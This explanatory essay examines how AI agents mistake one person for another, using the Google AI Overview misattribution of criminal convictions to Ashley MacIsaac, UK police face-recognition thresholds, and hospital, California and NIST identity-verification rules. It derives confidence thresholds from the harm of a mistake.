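# How sure an AI agent must be of a person's identity before it acts toward them

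## How an AI system comes to act on the wrong person

Identifying a person means deciding that a name, record, account or face belongs to a particular human being. Banks, hospitals and police forces have always made some mistakes in doing this, and AI agents now do it too. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools such as search, email or databases, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. An agent's consequential actions are those that change something for a real person, such as sending a message, disclosing information, refusing a request, making a payment or reporting someone to an authority. If an agent identifies the wrong person, it can harm a stranger even when it carries out every later step correctly.

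In December 2025, Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary that often appears above search results, attributed a false criminal record to Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton, Nova Scotia. According to iNFOnews' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender*, the summary listed convictions for sexual assault, internet luring, assaulting a woman and attempting to assault a minor, and stated that he was on the national sex offender registry. MacIsaac later learned that the material came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name.

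The Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, believed the summary. MacIsaac had offered to headline a concert there on 19 December. The band council confronted him with what it had found and cancelled his appearance, then apologised publicly once it discovered the error. Godin quotes the council in *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation* as explaining that it had relied on "incorrect information generated through an AI-assisted search".

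MacIsaac held off on rescheduling the show because he doubted that the correct facts could spread within a week, after so many people had shared the false ones. He worried about what a border officer might have done with the same summary. In a Canadian Press report on the radio station CKOM's website, he described fearing for his safety when he walked on stage a few days after learning of the accusation. He also wondered whether the error had caused an earlier cancellation in Mexico, though that is speculation. Google later amended the search results, according to *Incident 1316* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures.

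In February 2026 MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice, arguing that the company was liable because the AI Overview was defectively designed. Ridder (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reports that a notice of discontinuance dated 29 July ended the suit without giving a reason. No court tested any of the claims, so the suit settled nothing about liability.

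### Three questions inside one decision

A council that cancels a concert over a criminal record is judging that the record is the performer's, that it is accurate, and that it justifies cancelling.

In MacIsaac's case, mistaken identity alone was enough to make the claim about him false. The articles may have been accurate about the other man. Stronger proof of the convictions would not have helped MacIsaac, because a certified court file, though more reliable than a news article, would still have concerned someone else. An identity error can survive a careful fact-check when the checker confirms that the crime happened, that the court convicted, and that the registry lists the name, but doesn't check which person the name refers to.

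A better identity check would not resolve the conservative activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over false statements by its AI, because the dispute is about whether statements about Starbuck himself are true. Google tried to get out of the case and lost in July 2026 (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). An action can also be unacceptable when both the identity and the claim are correct, as when a system finds the right woman and gives her real home address to a man she is hiding from.

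The uncertainties also compound. Suppose an agent is 90 percent sure that a record belongs to the person in front of it, and 90 percent sure that the record is accurate whoever it belongs to. It can then be only about 81 percent sure (0.9 × 0.9) that the record is a true account of this person. An agent that reports only the reliability of its source leaves out the chance that the record belongs to someone else, which usually nobody has checked.

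The council reached the man it meant to reach but held the wrong record against him. The opposite error can also occur, as when a clinic's agent has the correct test result but emails it to another patient with the same name. Both are ways of acting on the wrong person, so an agent has to check that each record it uses belongs to the right person, as well as checking the identity of the recipient it selects.

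### Checking a claim and searching a crowd

The difficulty of establishing who someone is depends greatly on how the task begins. In verification, somebody claims an identity and the agent tests that claim against one record. For example, a customer gives a name and an account number, and the agent opens that account and compares the birth date. In identification, the agent starts from a description and looks for the person it fits. The candidates are the people or records that might be the right one, and the candidate pool is everyone the search could have returned.

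The same comparison performs very differently in the two settings. Say that it wrongly accepts a different person once in 1,000 tries. For a single claimed identity, a risk of 0.1 percent may be tolerable. Now run the comparison against 1,000 people, none of whom is the person sought. The expected number of wrong acceptances is 1,000 × 0.001, or one. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is

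1 − (1 − f)^N

where f is the rate of wrong acceptance per comparison and N is the number of candidates. With these figures that comes to about 63 percent, and with 10,000 candidates it exceeds 99.9 percent. Real people are not independent draws (relatives share surnames and addresses, and twins share a birth date too), so the formula is only a guide to the size of the problem. But a supplier who quotes an error rate for one-to-one checks has said very little about what will happen in a search.

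A search can also go wrong because the right person may not be in the pool. The web may have many pages about someone with the same or a very similar name and none about the right person. Most search tools rank whatever they have, so they return a top result even when none of the results is correct.

Agents may have to identify people without being explicitly asked to. A user who writes "email Daniel the contract" has one Daniel in mind, but the agent has a contact list with four. The AI Overview had a similar but less obvious task. The council was asking about a musician it already knew, while the software had to work out which person each web article was about, and the candidates included everyone called MacIsaac.

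### The two errors and who bears them

An identity decision can go wrong by treating two different people as one, which is a false match, or by failing to recognise that two records or descriptions belong to one person, which is a missed match. Treating the fiddler as the man in the news articles was a false match. It would have been a missed match if the council had searched for a performer who really did have such convictions and found nothing because the court had recorded them under his former name.

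A false match tends to harm someone outside the transaction. MacIsaac had no part in the council's search and no chance to object before the council read the result. People in his position often cannot correct the error early because they do not know that anyone has looked them up. The intended person may suffer too, for example by not receiving a payment that the agent sent to a namesake.

A missed match usually harms the person sought or the agent's user. For example, the agent tells a customer that she has no account, or an old friend never gets an invitation. Sometimes it harms third parties, such as an audience that a background check was supposed to protect.

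Users notice missed matches much more often than false ones. When an agent reports "No matching person found," the user complains or tries again. If it instead reports that it found Daniel and sent him the contract, the user discovers a mistake only if the wrong Daniel writes back. Developers who tune an agent on user complaints will therefore hear mostly about missed matches and be tempted to loosen the matching. Doing so reduces missed matches but increases false ones, and reducing both requires better evidence.

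### What agents can do to people in late 2026

Google's summary feature wrote a paragraph, and the people on a council read it and decided what to do. The feature is not an agent, but products now on sale are closer to being agents.

OpenAI launched its always-on personal agents, called dots, in September 2026 and opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot can start a refund request once the user approves, help rearrange the shifts at a volunteer event, and keep looking for sales leads as a small business grows. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, adds that the agents can sign in to websites through a password manager and, for users in the United States, complete purchases inside ChatGPT with the user's approval. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus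 users worldwide* that the agents will soon have their own email addresses. ChatGPT can also connect to Apple's iCloud to look up contacts, search and read mail, and send messages, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026).

Companies are also using similar systems to serve their customers. In July, OpenAI (2026) introduced Presence, which lets a company deploy agents that resolve customers' issues, use its own systems, take approved actions and escalate.

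Most of these steps affect another person. Rearranging a shift affects a volunteer, pursuing a sales lead may send a stranger an unwanted message, and a customer-service agent that opens the wrong account can change it or disclose what it contains. User approval is a safeguard, and OpenAI's *Introducing dots* has a separate heading for action review and approvals. But approval guards against acting on the wrong person only if the request shows something that would expose the mistake. A user who sees only "Send contract to Daniel?" will approve it whichever of the four Daniels the agent has chosen.

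### How one person gets taken for another

Shared names are the most familiar source of confusion, and the MacIsaac case shows that two people can be confused even when they have little in common. The published accounts mention a shared or similar name and a shared region, Atlantic Canada, but no birth date, occupation or photograph that tied the fiddler to the other man. A surname is a poor identifier (a detail used to tell people apart) when many people in a district share it.

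An AI system can also act on the wrong person because a record that was once correct is now out of date. The phone operator may have given the person's old number to a new subscriber, or the person may have left a firm where a successor now reads their mailbox. The name and contact details still match the record, so checking them against it more carefully won't reveal the error, and the only hint is the record's age.

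Merged facts are harder to undo. Software that compiles a profile from many pages can attach one person's convictions to another person's career, producing a profile that fits no real person. Something similar may have happened to James Keene, an author and self-described former FBI operative whose story became the television series "Black Bird". Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes his complaint that AI Overviews repeatedly described him as serving a life sentence without parole. One version cited Wikipedia, although by his account the Wikipedia article didn't say this. The allegations are unproven, and nobody has established where the claim about a life sentence came from, but a mix-up with somebody else in the same story is an obvious possibility. A merged profile also makes later checks unreliable, because an agent that compares a new document with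 it will find agreement whichever of the two people the document concerns.

Face-recognition software measures how similar two images are and, in a search, returns the closest faces from its gallery of stored images. A larger gallery is more likely to contain a stranger who closely resembles the person in the picture, and police have wrongly arrested people after such matches. An innocent person found this way will also look right to a human reviewer, because the software returned him for his resemblance.

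The last kind of error does not require the two people to resemble each other. An agent can identify someone correctly at the start of a task and still act on someone else because it switches to another valid identifier along the way. It may copy a customer number from the neighbouring row of a table, carry over an email address from the previous task, or accept the wrong autocomplete suggestion. The receiving system does not flag the switch, because the number is real and the account is open. Many numbering schemes include a final check digit, computed from the others, which catches most typing errors but cannot detect that one valid number has replaced another.

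### The order of the work

Deciding whether to act means comparing the match probability with the required confidence. The match probability is the probability that the candidate is the person sought, given all the evidence and the candidate pool. The required confidence is the match probability below which a given action should not go ahead. It depends on the harm a mistake would do, so whoever deploys the agent should set it before the search starts, when no plausible candidate can make a lower threshold look reasonable.

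The agent then scores how well the candidate's identifiers fit the person sought, and counts how many other people would fit about as well. Its stated confidence also has to be checked, because a system can report 95 percent confidence and be right far less often. If the match probability still meets the requirement after these steps, the agent is sure enough of the person's identity to act, though the action may still be wrong for other reasons. If it falls short, the agent checks further or stops. Afterwards, somebody has to measure how often the agent reached the wrong person and correct the mistakes, including those nobody complained about.

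## Setting the required confidence from the harm of a mistake

An agent that is 90 percent sure of someone's identity may be sure enough to send a greeting but not to freeze a bank account, because a mistaken freeze does far more harm. A short calculation gives the required confidence from estimates of the harm and the benefit.

Let p be the match probability, B the good that the action does if the candidate is the right person, and H the harm it does if the candidate is someone else. Doing nothing counts as zero. The expected result of acting is

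pB − (1 − p)H

and this is above zero only when

p > H / (H + B)

Suppose a clinic's agent is about to email a test result. Sending it to the wrong patient would do 1,000 units of harm, and sending it to the right one would do 50 units of good. The required confidence is 1,000/(1,000 + 50), or 95.2 percent. At that level, the agent emails 20 right patients for every wrong one, so the total good (20 × 50) equals the harm (1,000). Both can be measured in pounds, hours or any other shared unit, since only the ratio of harm to good affects the required confidence.

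Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave the general version for software that sorts cases into classes. The designer sets a cost for each combination of decision and true class, and the software picks the decision with the lowest expected cost. Elkan also warned against cost tables that are economically incoherent. One easy mistake here is to count B twice, as a gain when the agent acts on the right person and as a loss when it fails to. This lowers the threshold to H/(H + 2B), which is 90.9 percent for the clinic, so the agent emails results that it should have held back.

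### When the agent can check first

Usually the agent can also check, for instance by asking the patient to confirm a birth date. Suppose that a check costs c and settles the matter. The agent pays c every time, gains B if the candidate turns out to be the right person, and does no harm if not, so the expected result of checking is pB − c. Comparing this with the other two options gives two limits:

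- Act at once only if p > 1 − c/H.
- Drop the matter if p < c/B.

The range between these limits is the review band, where the agent should check. If the clinic loses 2 units by checking, the agent should email the result at once only above 99.8 percent and drop the matter only below 4 percent. For a candidate at 97 percent, the expected value is 18.5 units if the agent acts at once and 46.5 if it checks first, because checking loses 2 units but avoids an expected harm of 30. If the agent could not check, it should send the email.

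The upper limit does not depend on the benefit B. The agent can still act after the check, so a large benefit is no reason to skip it. Delay is a reason to skip it, and any loss from delay is counted in c. Once c reaches HB/(H + B), which is 47.6 units for the clinic, checking is never worthwhile and the required confidence falls back to 95.2 percent.

The idea of leaving doubtful cases undecided comes from pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for when to reject a pattern instead of classifying it, and described how errors trade off against rejections. As Dalitz explains the rule, the system rejects a pattern when every class has a probability below 1 − t. If an error does harm H and a rejection does harm c, then t is c/H and Chow's cut-off is the clinic's 99.8 percent. Record linkage, the statistical matching of files,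 also uses two cut-offs with a review zone between them.

Chow assumed that the system has the true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that his rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If the clinic's agent reports 99.8 percent for candidates whose real match probability is 97 percent, the expected harm per email is 30 units instead of 2.

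Real checks also fail. If a check always confirms the right patient but lets through one wrong patient in ten, the upper limit hardly changes, while the lower limit rises from 4 percent to 68 percent. (With a pass rate of e for wrong people, the lower limit is (c + eH)/(B + eH).) When the candidate is probably the wrong patient, the agent relies on the check to catch the mistake, and a check that misses a tenth of wrong patients is too unreliable for that.

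### From a neutral message to a police report

The table below applies the formulas to five actions. The values of H, B and c are invented, so anyone deploying an agent would have to replace them with their own estimates.

| Action | H | B | c | Required confidence, no check available | Act at once above | Drop below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a neutral message | 5 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 80% | 20% |
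| Refusing a service | 200 | 50 | 2 | 80% | 99% | 4% |
| Freezing an account | 500 | 200 | 2 | 71.4% | 99.6% | 1% |
| Disclosing a record | 1,000 | 50 | 2 | 95.2% | 99.8% | 4% |
| Reporting someone to the police | 20,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 90.9% | 99.9% | 1% |

A message belongs in the first row only if a stranger would learn nothing from it. "Please call the clinic" may qualify, but "Your HIV test result is ready" discloses a record even without an attachment.

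If the agent can't check a person's identity, it needs less confidence to freeze an account than to refuse a service, because stopping a theft has such a large benefit. Once a check is available, freezing an account needs more confidence than refusing a service. A mistaken police report does enough harm to justify a burdensome check. Even at 99 percent confidence, the agent should still accept a burden of up to 200 units to make sure.

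H depends partly on how quickly somebody can undo the mistake. Suppose a frozen account does its owner 50 units of harm a day. If the bank takes ten days to reopen it, H is 500. If the bank takes one day, H is 50, and the confidence required to act at once falls from 99.6 to 96 percent. A bank that corrects its mistakes quickly can therefore justify acting on weaker evidence. It should calculate H from the time its corrections actually take, including the time before the customer notices. Quick correction doesn't lower H for a disclosure, because the recipient can't be made to forget the record. Correction also failed to undo the harm to the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, who got an apology and an amended search result but still lost his concert.

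A company that counts only its own losses will set H too low when a mistake harms someone who has never dealt with the agent. If a misdirected record does 50 units of harm to the company through complaints and 1,000 to the stranger, using the company's figure cuts the required confidence from 95.2 to 50 percent without a check, and from 99.8 to 96 percent with one. A stranger, unlike a customer, gets nothing in return for the risk of a mix-up, which is a reason to count the harm to them in full and perhaps to give it extra weight.

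An agent that takes a million actions, each with a match probability of 99.9 percent, can be expected to act on the wrong person about 1,000 times. This volume does not change the calculation for a single action. For the disclosures in the table, a check at 99.9 percent would still impose a burden of 2 units to prevent an expected harm of 1. But the 1,000 mistakes together do a million units of harm, so an improvement that halved them, such as collecting one more identifier from every customer, would be worth a total burden of up to 500,000 units. The errors may also cluster, because an agent that once confuses two people with the same name is likely to do so every time it searches for either of them.

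Emergencies can lower the required confidence. Some British police forces use live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. According to PoliticsHome's *Home Office Not Monitoring How Police Use Live Facial Recognition*, Suffolk Police normally keep their similarity threshold at 0.55 or above but say they might lower it to look for suspects just after a terrorist attack. In the formula, B is then very large, and the delay caused by each check does more harm. But H may also rise, because a false match would send officers who expect a terrorist towards an innocent person.

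### The threshold that British police raised and then lowered

The dispute over the United Kingdom's Police National Database is an example of an organisation having to choose a threshold under pressure. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the database's face-search software, police run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, and the software returns similar faces. A trained operator compares these with the picture by eye and passes any match to an investigating officer, who must look for other evidence before acting on it.

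The Home Office commissioned the tests from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how testers used photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) to search about 180,000 custody photographs. The database held another picture of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in 3,914 others, so any face the software returned in those 3,914 was a false match.

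The software gives each face a similarity score and leaves out those below a chosen threshold. A score of 0.8 does not mean an 80 percent probability of a match. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.9 percent, but it returned a false match in every search for a person who was absent. At a threshold of 0.8, it found the right person 99.0 percent of the time and returned a false match in 2.7 percent of the searches where the person was absent. At 0.9, it returned no false matches but found the right person only 91.9 percent of the time.

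Those averages conceal large differences between groups:

| Group | Right person found at 0.9 | False matches at 0.8 | False matches at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 92.1% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 90.5% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| Asian women | 96.9% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false-match rate for each ethnic group as a whole was 0.04 percent for White volunteers, 4.0 percent for Asian volunteers and 5.5 percent for Black volunteers. It was 3.8 percent for women and 1.5 percent for men. The White figure comes from two false matches at most, so the exact ratio between the groups is uncertain, but the laboratory found the gap statistically significant. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the disparity in false matches, but the software missed more Black volunteers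 than Asian volunteers, finding 86.9 percent and 97.9 percent of them respectively.

A score above 0.8 is therefore much weaker evidence for some people than for others. Suppose the database holds the right person in half of all searches. At the laboratory's rates, a face returned above 0.8 is the right one about 99.9 percent of the time in a search for a White woman and about 91 percent of the time in a search for a Black woman. If the database holds the right person in only one search in ten, the figures are about 99 and 53 percent. A police force that wanted the same match probability for everyone could set a different threshold for each group, but its software would then have to classify people by race. A simpler remedy is to set one threshold high enough for the group with the most false matches, although the software will then miss more people.

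These errors affect people whose custody photographs are in the database, not the unknown person in the submitted picture. Most of those affected belong to the same group as the person in the picture. The laboratory estimated who would be falsely matched at the top of the list, at a threshold of 0.7, if the police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. Black women would be 9 percent of the people falsely matched, although they account for about 1 percent of arrests. White men would be 29 percent, although they account for 69 percent of arrests.

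The test was also easier than police work. Its photographs were mostly sharp, and the real database is about 100 times larger. At a threshold of 0.85, the software returned a false match in 0.2 percent of the searches where the person was absent. That rate would rise to roughly 19 percent with a database of 19 million, by the earlier formula for independent comparisons. A threshold that produced no errors in the test could therefore still produce them in use.

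Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey use internal documents to describe what followed in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56 percent to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer investigative leads and that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". The council reversed its decision the month after making it.

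The Home Office and the council refused to tell the reporters what threshold the police now use. The Home Office says that at the operational setting the software finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches where that person is present. That fits a threshold of about 0.8 or lower in the laboratory's test, where 0.85 gave 97.4 percent.

The forces' argument for a low threshold was reasonable, because an operator checks each face the software lists before anything happens to that person. The threshold therefore marks the bottom of the review band, and it should be low if checking takes a trained operator little effort and catching a rapist matters a great deal. But the drop from 56 to 14 percent does not measure how much the police lost, because a lead can point to the wrong person. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced correct matches by only about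 7 percentage points. Either many of the lost leads were false, or blurry CCTV pictures score so much lower than the test photographs that the police lost many true matches too. It is not clear from the published accounts which happened, though the forces could have found out by following up a sample of the leads that the higher threshold removed.

The argument also depends on how well the police check possible matches. According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, but nobody knows how many people the police questioned by mistake. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a company that sells face-comparison software, reports that an official inspection has since found that some officers relied too heavily on possible matches without checking them sufficiently, and that forces did not always record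 their searches. The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74 percent, or about 215,000, returned at least one possible match. If the checks fail to rule out even a small share of the wrong people, the case for a low threshold becomes much weaker, as it did for the clinic.

The Home Office's main response to the bias has been to buy new software, made by Idemia. Its *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software reports that some settings give high accuracy with no significant difference between groups. The department originally expected the software to be in use in 2026, but its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says that forces can start using it in 2027. Better software makes the trade-off less severe, but somebody still has to choose the setting. The police will be able to consider changing it as a matter of operational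 policy, and forces could press for a lower threshold again.

Outside oversight has been slow. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the privacy regulator, learned of the bias only in late 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the regulator was still urging forces to follow its recommendations.

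The government announced in November 2026 that it would legislate to make police technology pass independent tests for bias and to let a new watchdog seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan, but in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) he asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and who would judge whether a particular use was effective and acceptable. Whoever answers those questions will strongly influence how much weight a false match gets relative to a missed one.

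### Trading a stranger's harm against other people's benefit

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that "Convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He was objecting to the reversal of the threshold, but his objection also applies to the cost rule. Without a check, the clinic could use its figures to justify exposing one stranger's medical record as long as 21 other patients get their results by email. The stranger did not agree to this and gains nothing from it. The benefits are small and go to 21 different people, so no one receives the total and could use it to compensate the stranger. On this view, people have a claim against being exposed or treated as suspects by mistake, and convenience for many others doesn't weaken that claim.

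Any fixed rule implies a rate of error. Some of the people who pass a rule such as "Act only if the name, birth date and postcode all agree" will be the wrong ones, and an organisation that adopts it has accepted harm to them. A required confidence of p implies that the harm of a wrong action is p/(1 − p) times the benefit of a right one. Someone who requires 99 percent confidence, with no further check available, is treating a wrong action as 99 times as bad as a right one is good. William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer gives a ratio of ten, which corresponds to a required confidence of 90.9 percent. The only way to avoid every false match is never to act, but then patients miss their results and police leave violent offenders unidentified, which also harms innocent people.

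This reply shows that a rule without numbers doesn't free anyone from responsibility for mistakes, but it doesn't show that every benefit to others should lower the required confidence. Whoever deploys an agent could decide how much risk it may fairly impose on a person who never chose to use it, and hold the risk to that cap however large B becomes. If the cap on wrong police reports were one in 10,000, the agent would need 99.99 percent confidence instead of the 99.9 percent in the table. The cap also protects against overoptimistic estimates of B, which are easy to make when the purpose is catching criminals.

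Much of the conflict disappears when a check is available, because the benefit to others no longer affects the upper limit. The harm to the stranger is then weighed only against the time and effort of checking, and few people would defend exposing someone's medical record to save a minute of staff time. People still disagree about how much checking a stranger is owed, and strangers can take part in that debate only if they know the threshold and the error rates. When Britain's police chiefs lowered the threshold again, the people in the custody database didn't know the threshold or the error rates.

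## What existing identification rules require

Few organisations use the harm of a mistake to calculate how sure they must be of a person's identity. Hospitals, government websites and armies rely on written rules. Most of these rules list the evidence someone needs before acting, but give no probability. The rules were written for human staff, but agents now do some of the same work.

### Two identifiers for every patient

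The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force since January 2026, require the US hospitals it accredits to use at least two patient identifiers when they provide care, treatment or services. Acceptable identifiers include a medical record number, a telephone number, and a bar code that contains two or more person-specific details. A room number or location doesn't count, presumably because a different patient may now be in the bed.

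The goals replaced an older set of hospital rules without adding requirements, according to OR Manager (2025), a trade publication for operating-room managers. Outpatient clinics still follow the older set. According to the Joint Commission's *National Patient Safety Goals*, the rule is meant to establish that this is the person who should receive the treatment and to match the treatment to that person. An agent that emails test results likewise has to establish that this is the person who should receive them and match the results to that person.

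Some accompanying hospital rules address specific kinds of mix-up. Staff must label blood and other specimen containers in front of the patient, since a nurse who labels the tubes later can put one patient's valid number on another patient's blood. Before an invasive procedure, the whole team must stop and agree on the patient's identity, the site and the procedure. The most dangerous actions therefore get an extra check, but staff must check two identifiers whether they are giving a vitamin tablet or chemotherapy.

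Newborns need distinct methods of identification, because many have no first name yet and a ward may hold several called "Babygirl" with similar surnames. The Joint Commission suggests, among other methods, building the mother's first name into the baby's, as in "Smith, Judy Girl". Jason Adelman, a physician who studies wrong-patient errors, tested a similar scheme with colleagues in *Use of Temporary Names for Newborns and Associated Risks* (2015). Wrong-patient orders in two neonatal intensive care units fell by about 36 percent after the change. The study was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have contributed, but the result suggests that a more distinctive identifier can prevent mistakes without extra checking by staff.

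### Trials of a second identity check

Clinicians order drugs and tests through a patient's electronic record, and sometimes they have the wrong record open. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* cites research showing that clinicians place more than 99.9 percent of orders for the correct patient. The rest still amount to about 600,000 orders a year in the United States. In emergency departments, where clinicians work under pressure and care for several patients at once, the estimated rate of wrong-patient orders is up to 2 in 1,000.

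Wrong-patient orders are hard to count because nobody records most of them. Adelman and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, looked for a pattern they called retract-and-reorder, in which a clinician places an order, cancels it within ten minutes, then places the same order for a different patient within another ten. When the researchers contacted clinicians soon after 223 such events, they found that 170 (76 percent) were wrong-patient orders. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023), a review of 15 papers, lists the method as one of the two most common automated ways to find these errors. The method catches only mistakes that clinicians notice and correct quickly, so the true error rate could be higher.

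Adelman's team then ran a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and about 900,000 ordering sessions. One group saw an alert with the patient's identity and had to click to confirm it. Another had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before ordering, and a control group ordered as usual. The alert reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16 percent (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 28 percent). Typing the details reduced the odds by 40 percent (29 to 50 percent).

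Initials, sex and age helped here because the clinician was confusing only a handful of patients and mainly needed a reason to stop and look. They would not be enough to find one person in a city. The larger effect of typing suggests that many people click through an alert without reading it. An AI agent's approval request may have the same weakness if it needs only a click.

Even the better check prevented about 40 percent of the errors. If clinicians choose the wrong patient in one session in 1,000, the check prevents one error for every 2,500 sessions. If typing the details takes seven seconds, clinicians spend nearly five hours typing for each error prevented. That is little time if the order is for a dangerous drug, but a lot if the clinician would have corrected the error harmlessly a minute later.

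Limiting clinicians to one open patient record at a time made little difference to error rates in a trial of 3,356 clinicians that Adelman and colleagues published in 2019. There were 90.7 errors per 100,000 ordering sessions in the restricted group and 88.0 in the group allowed up to four open records. This may be because many clinicians in the second group had only one record open anyway.

Displaying a patient's photograph to confirm identity takes no extra time. The study of photographs in electronic records, which covered about 2.6 million orders, found significantly fewer wrong-patient orders when the record displayed the patient's picture. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found 40 percent lower odds of an error for patients with a photograph at a children's hospital system. Neither study randomised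 the patients, so those with photographs may have differed in other ways.

### Two grades of certainty in California

California privacy law lets residents ask a business what personal information it holds about them. A business that answers an impostor breaches someone's privacy, so the state's regulations set out how sure it must be of the requester's identity.

The required certainty rises with the sensitivity of the information disclosed. Under *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 11 § 7062*, a business must verify the requester to a "reasonable degree of certainty" if it discloses only the categories of information it holds, such as "purchase history". This may include matching at least two data points. To disclose the information itself, the business needs a "reasonably high degree of certainty", which may include matching at least three data points. The requester then also signs a declaration under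 penalty of perjury.

The regulation gives no percentage for either grade of certainty. Two details are enough only if the business has already determined that they are reliable for verifying that consumer. A shop might ask what the customer bought recently, which a stranger is less likely to know than a birth date. For requests to delete or correct information, the business chooses the grade based on how sensitive the information is and how much harm an unauthorised change would do. Deleting family photographs may need the higher grade, while deleting browsing history may need only the lower one.

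If a business cannot verify someone's identity well enough to release the requested information, it must consider whether it can disclose the categories of information instead. It must never disclose certain details in reply to such a request, including Social Security numbers and account passwords, however sure it is of the person's identity. An agent could likewise give a less revealing answer when it is only moderately sure who someone is, and keep a short list of things it never sends.

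Nobody appears to have published an error rate for California's standard. The closest evidence comes from Europe, where James Pavur and Casey Knerr tested similar data-access rights in 2019. With his fiancée's consent, Pavur requested her data from 150 organisations, giving them only weak evidence that the request came from her. Of the 83 that held data about her, 24 percent released it without properly verifying the requester. A legal duty to verify identity did not ensure that organisations did so, though practice may have improved since.

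### Deleting a stranger's record by mistake

California also runs a platform where residents can tell every registered data broker to delete their information. Data brokers are companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. Brokers had to start processing the platform's requests on 1 August 2026 and must collect new ones at least every 45 days, according to Mondaq's *Is Your Business a Data Broker*.

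The broker has to decide which of its records belong to the person who made the request. An early draft of the rules would have required the broker to delete a record if more than 50 percent of the identifiers matched. For a list containing a name, birth date and zip code, matching two of the three would have been enough, so twins who live together would have matched each other. The state dropped this standard, and the advertising industry welcomed the decision in its *Public Comment on Accessible Deletion Mechanism*.

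The final rules, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism*, set no percentage and require a stricter method. The platform supplies lists of hashed identifiers, such as email addresses, phone numbers, or a combination of name, birth date and zip code. A hash is a code computed from the original text, and even a small change in the text produces a different code. The broker puts its own records into a standard format (Björn O'Connor-López becomes "bjornoconnorlopez"), hashes them the same way and looks for identical codes. For a combined list, it hashes each identifier, joins the hashes and hashes the result, so every identifier in the combination must match.

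Requiring a match on a combination of details that includes first name and zip code protects twins with different first names but misses a person whose record has an old zip code. Brokers can recover some of these matches because they must normally use every list that fits the data they hold, and an email address may match where the combination failed. A matching email address alone can be enough for deletion, although an address shared by a couple does not identify either of them.

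If one identifier matches several people in the broker's records, the broker must stop selling or sharing the information of all of them, but it does not delete their records. This gives the person who made the request some protection, and the others lose little. The broker may not contact the consumer to verify the request, which would be the natural check for a clinic, so the rules give it a milder action than deletion for ambiguous cases.

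### Assurance levels for online services

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes rules for checking the identity of people who open accounts with online government services. Federal agencies must follow them, and private companies can choose to. Under NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management*, an organisation first estimates the harm an impostor could do, including to people who never use the service. It rates the impact as low, moderate or high, and the rating determines which of three identity assurance levels it starts from. It then considers the harm the identity system itself could do, such as shutting out legitimate users, and can adjust the level or the checks.

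The evidence for each level is set out by Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*. They grade documents and accounts as fair, strong or superior:

- **Level 1** suits a service where users can see or change limited information about themselves. It requires one piece of evidence of any grade, which could be a mobile phone account.
- **Level 2** suits a service where users can change financial details, such as the account that receives a payment. It requires one superior piece of evidence, two strong ones, or one strong and one fair.
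- **Level 3** suits people with access to many highly sensitive records. It requires the same evidence as level 2, but a trained person must supervise the process at a controlled site and collect a biometric sample, such as a fingerprint or facial image.

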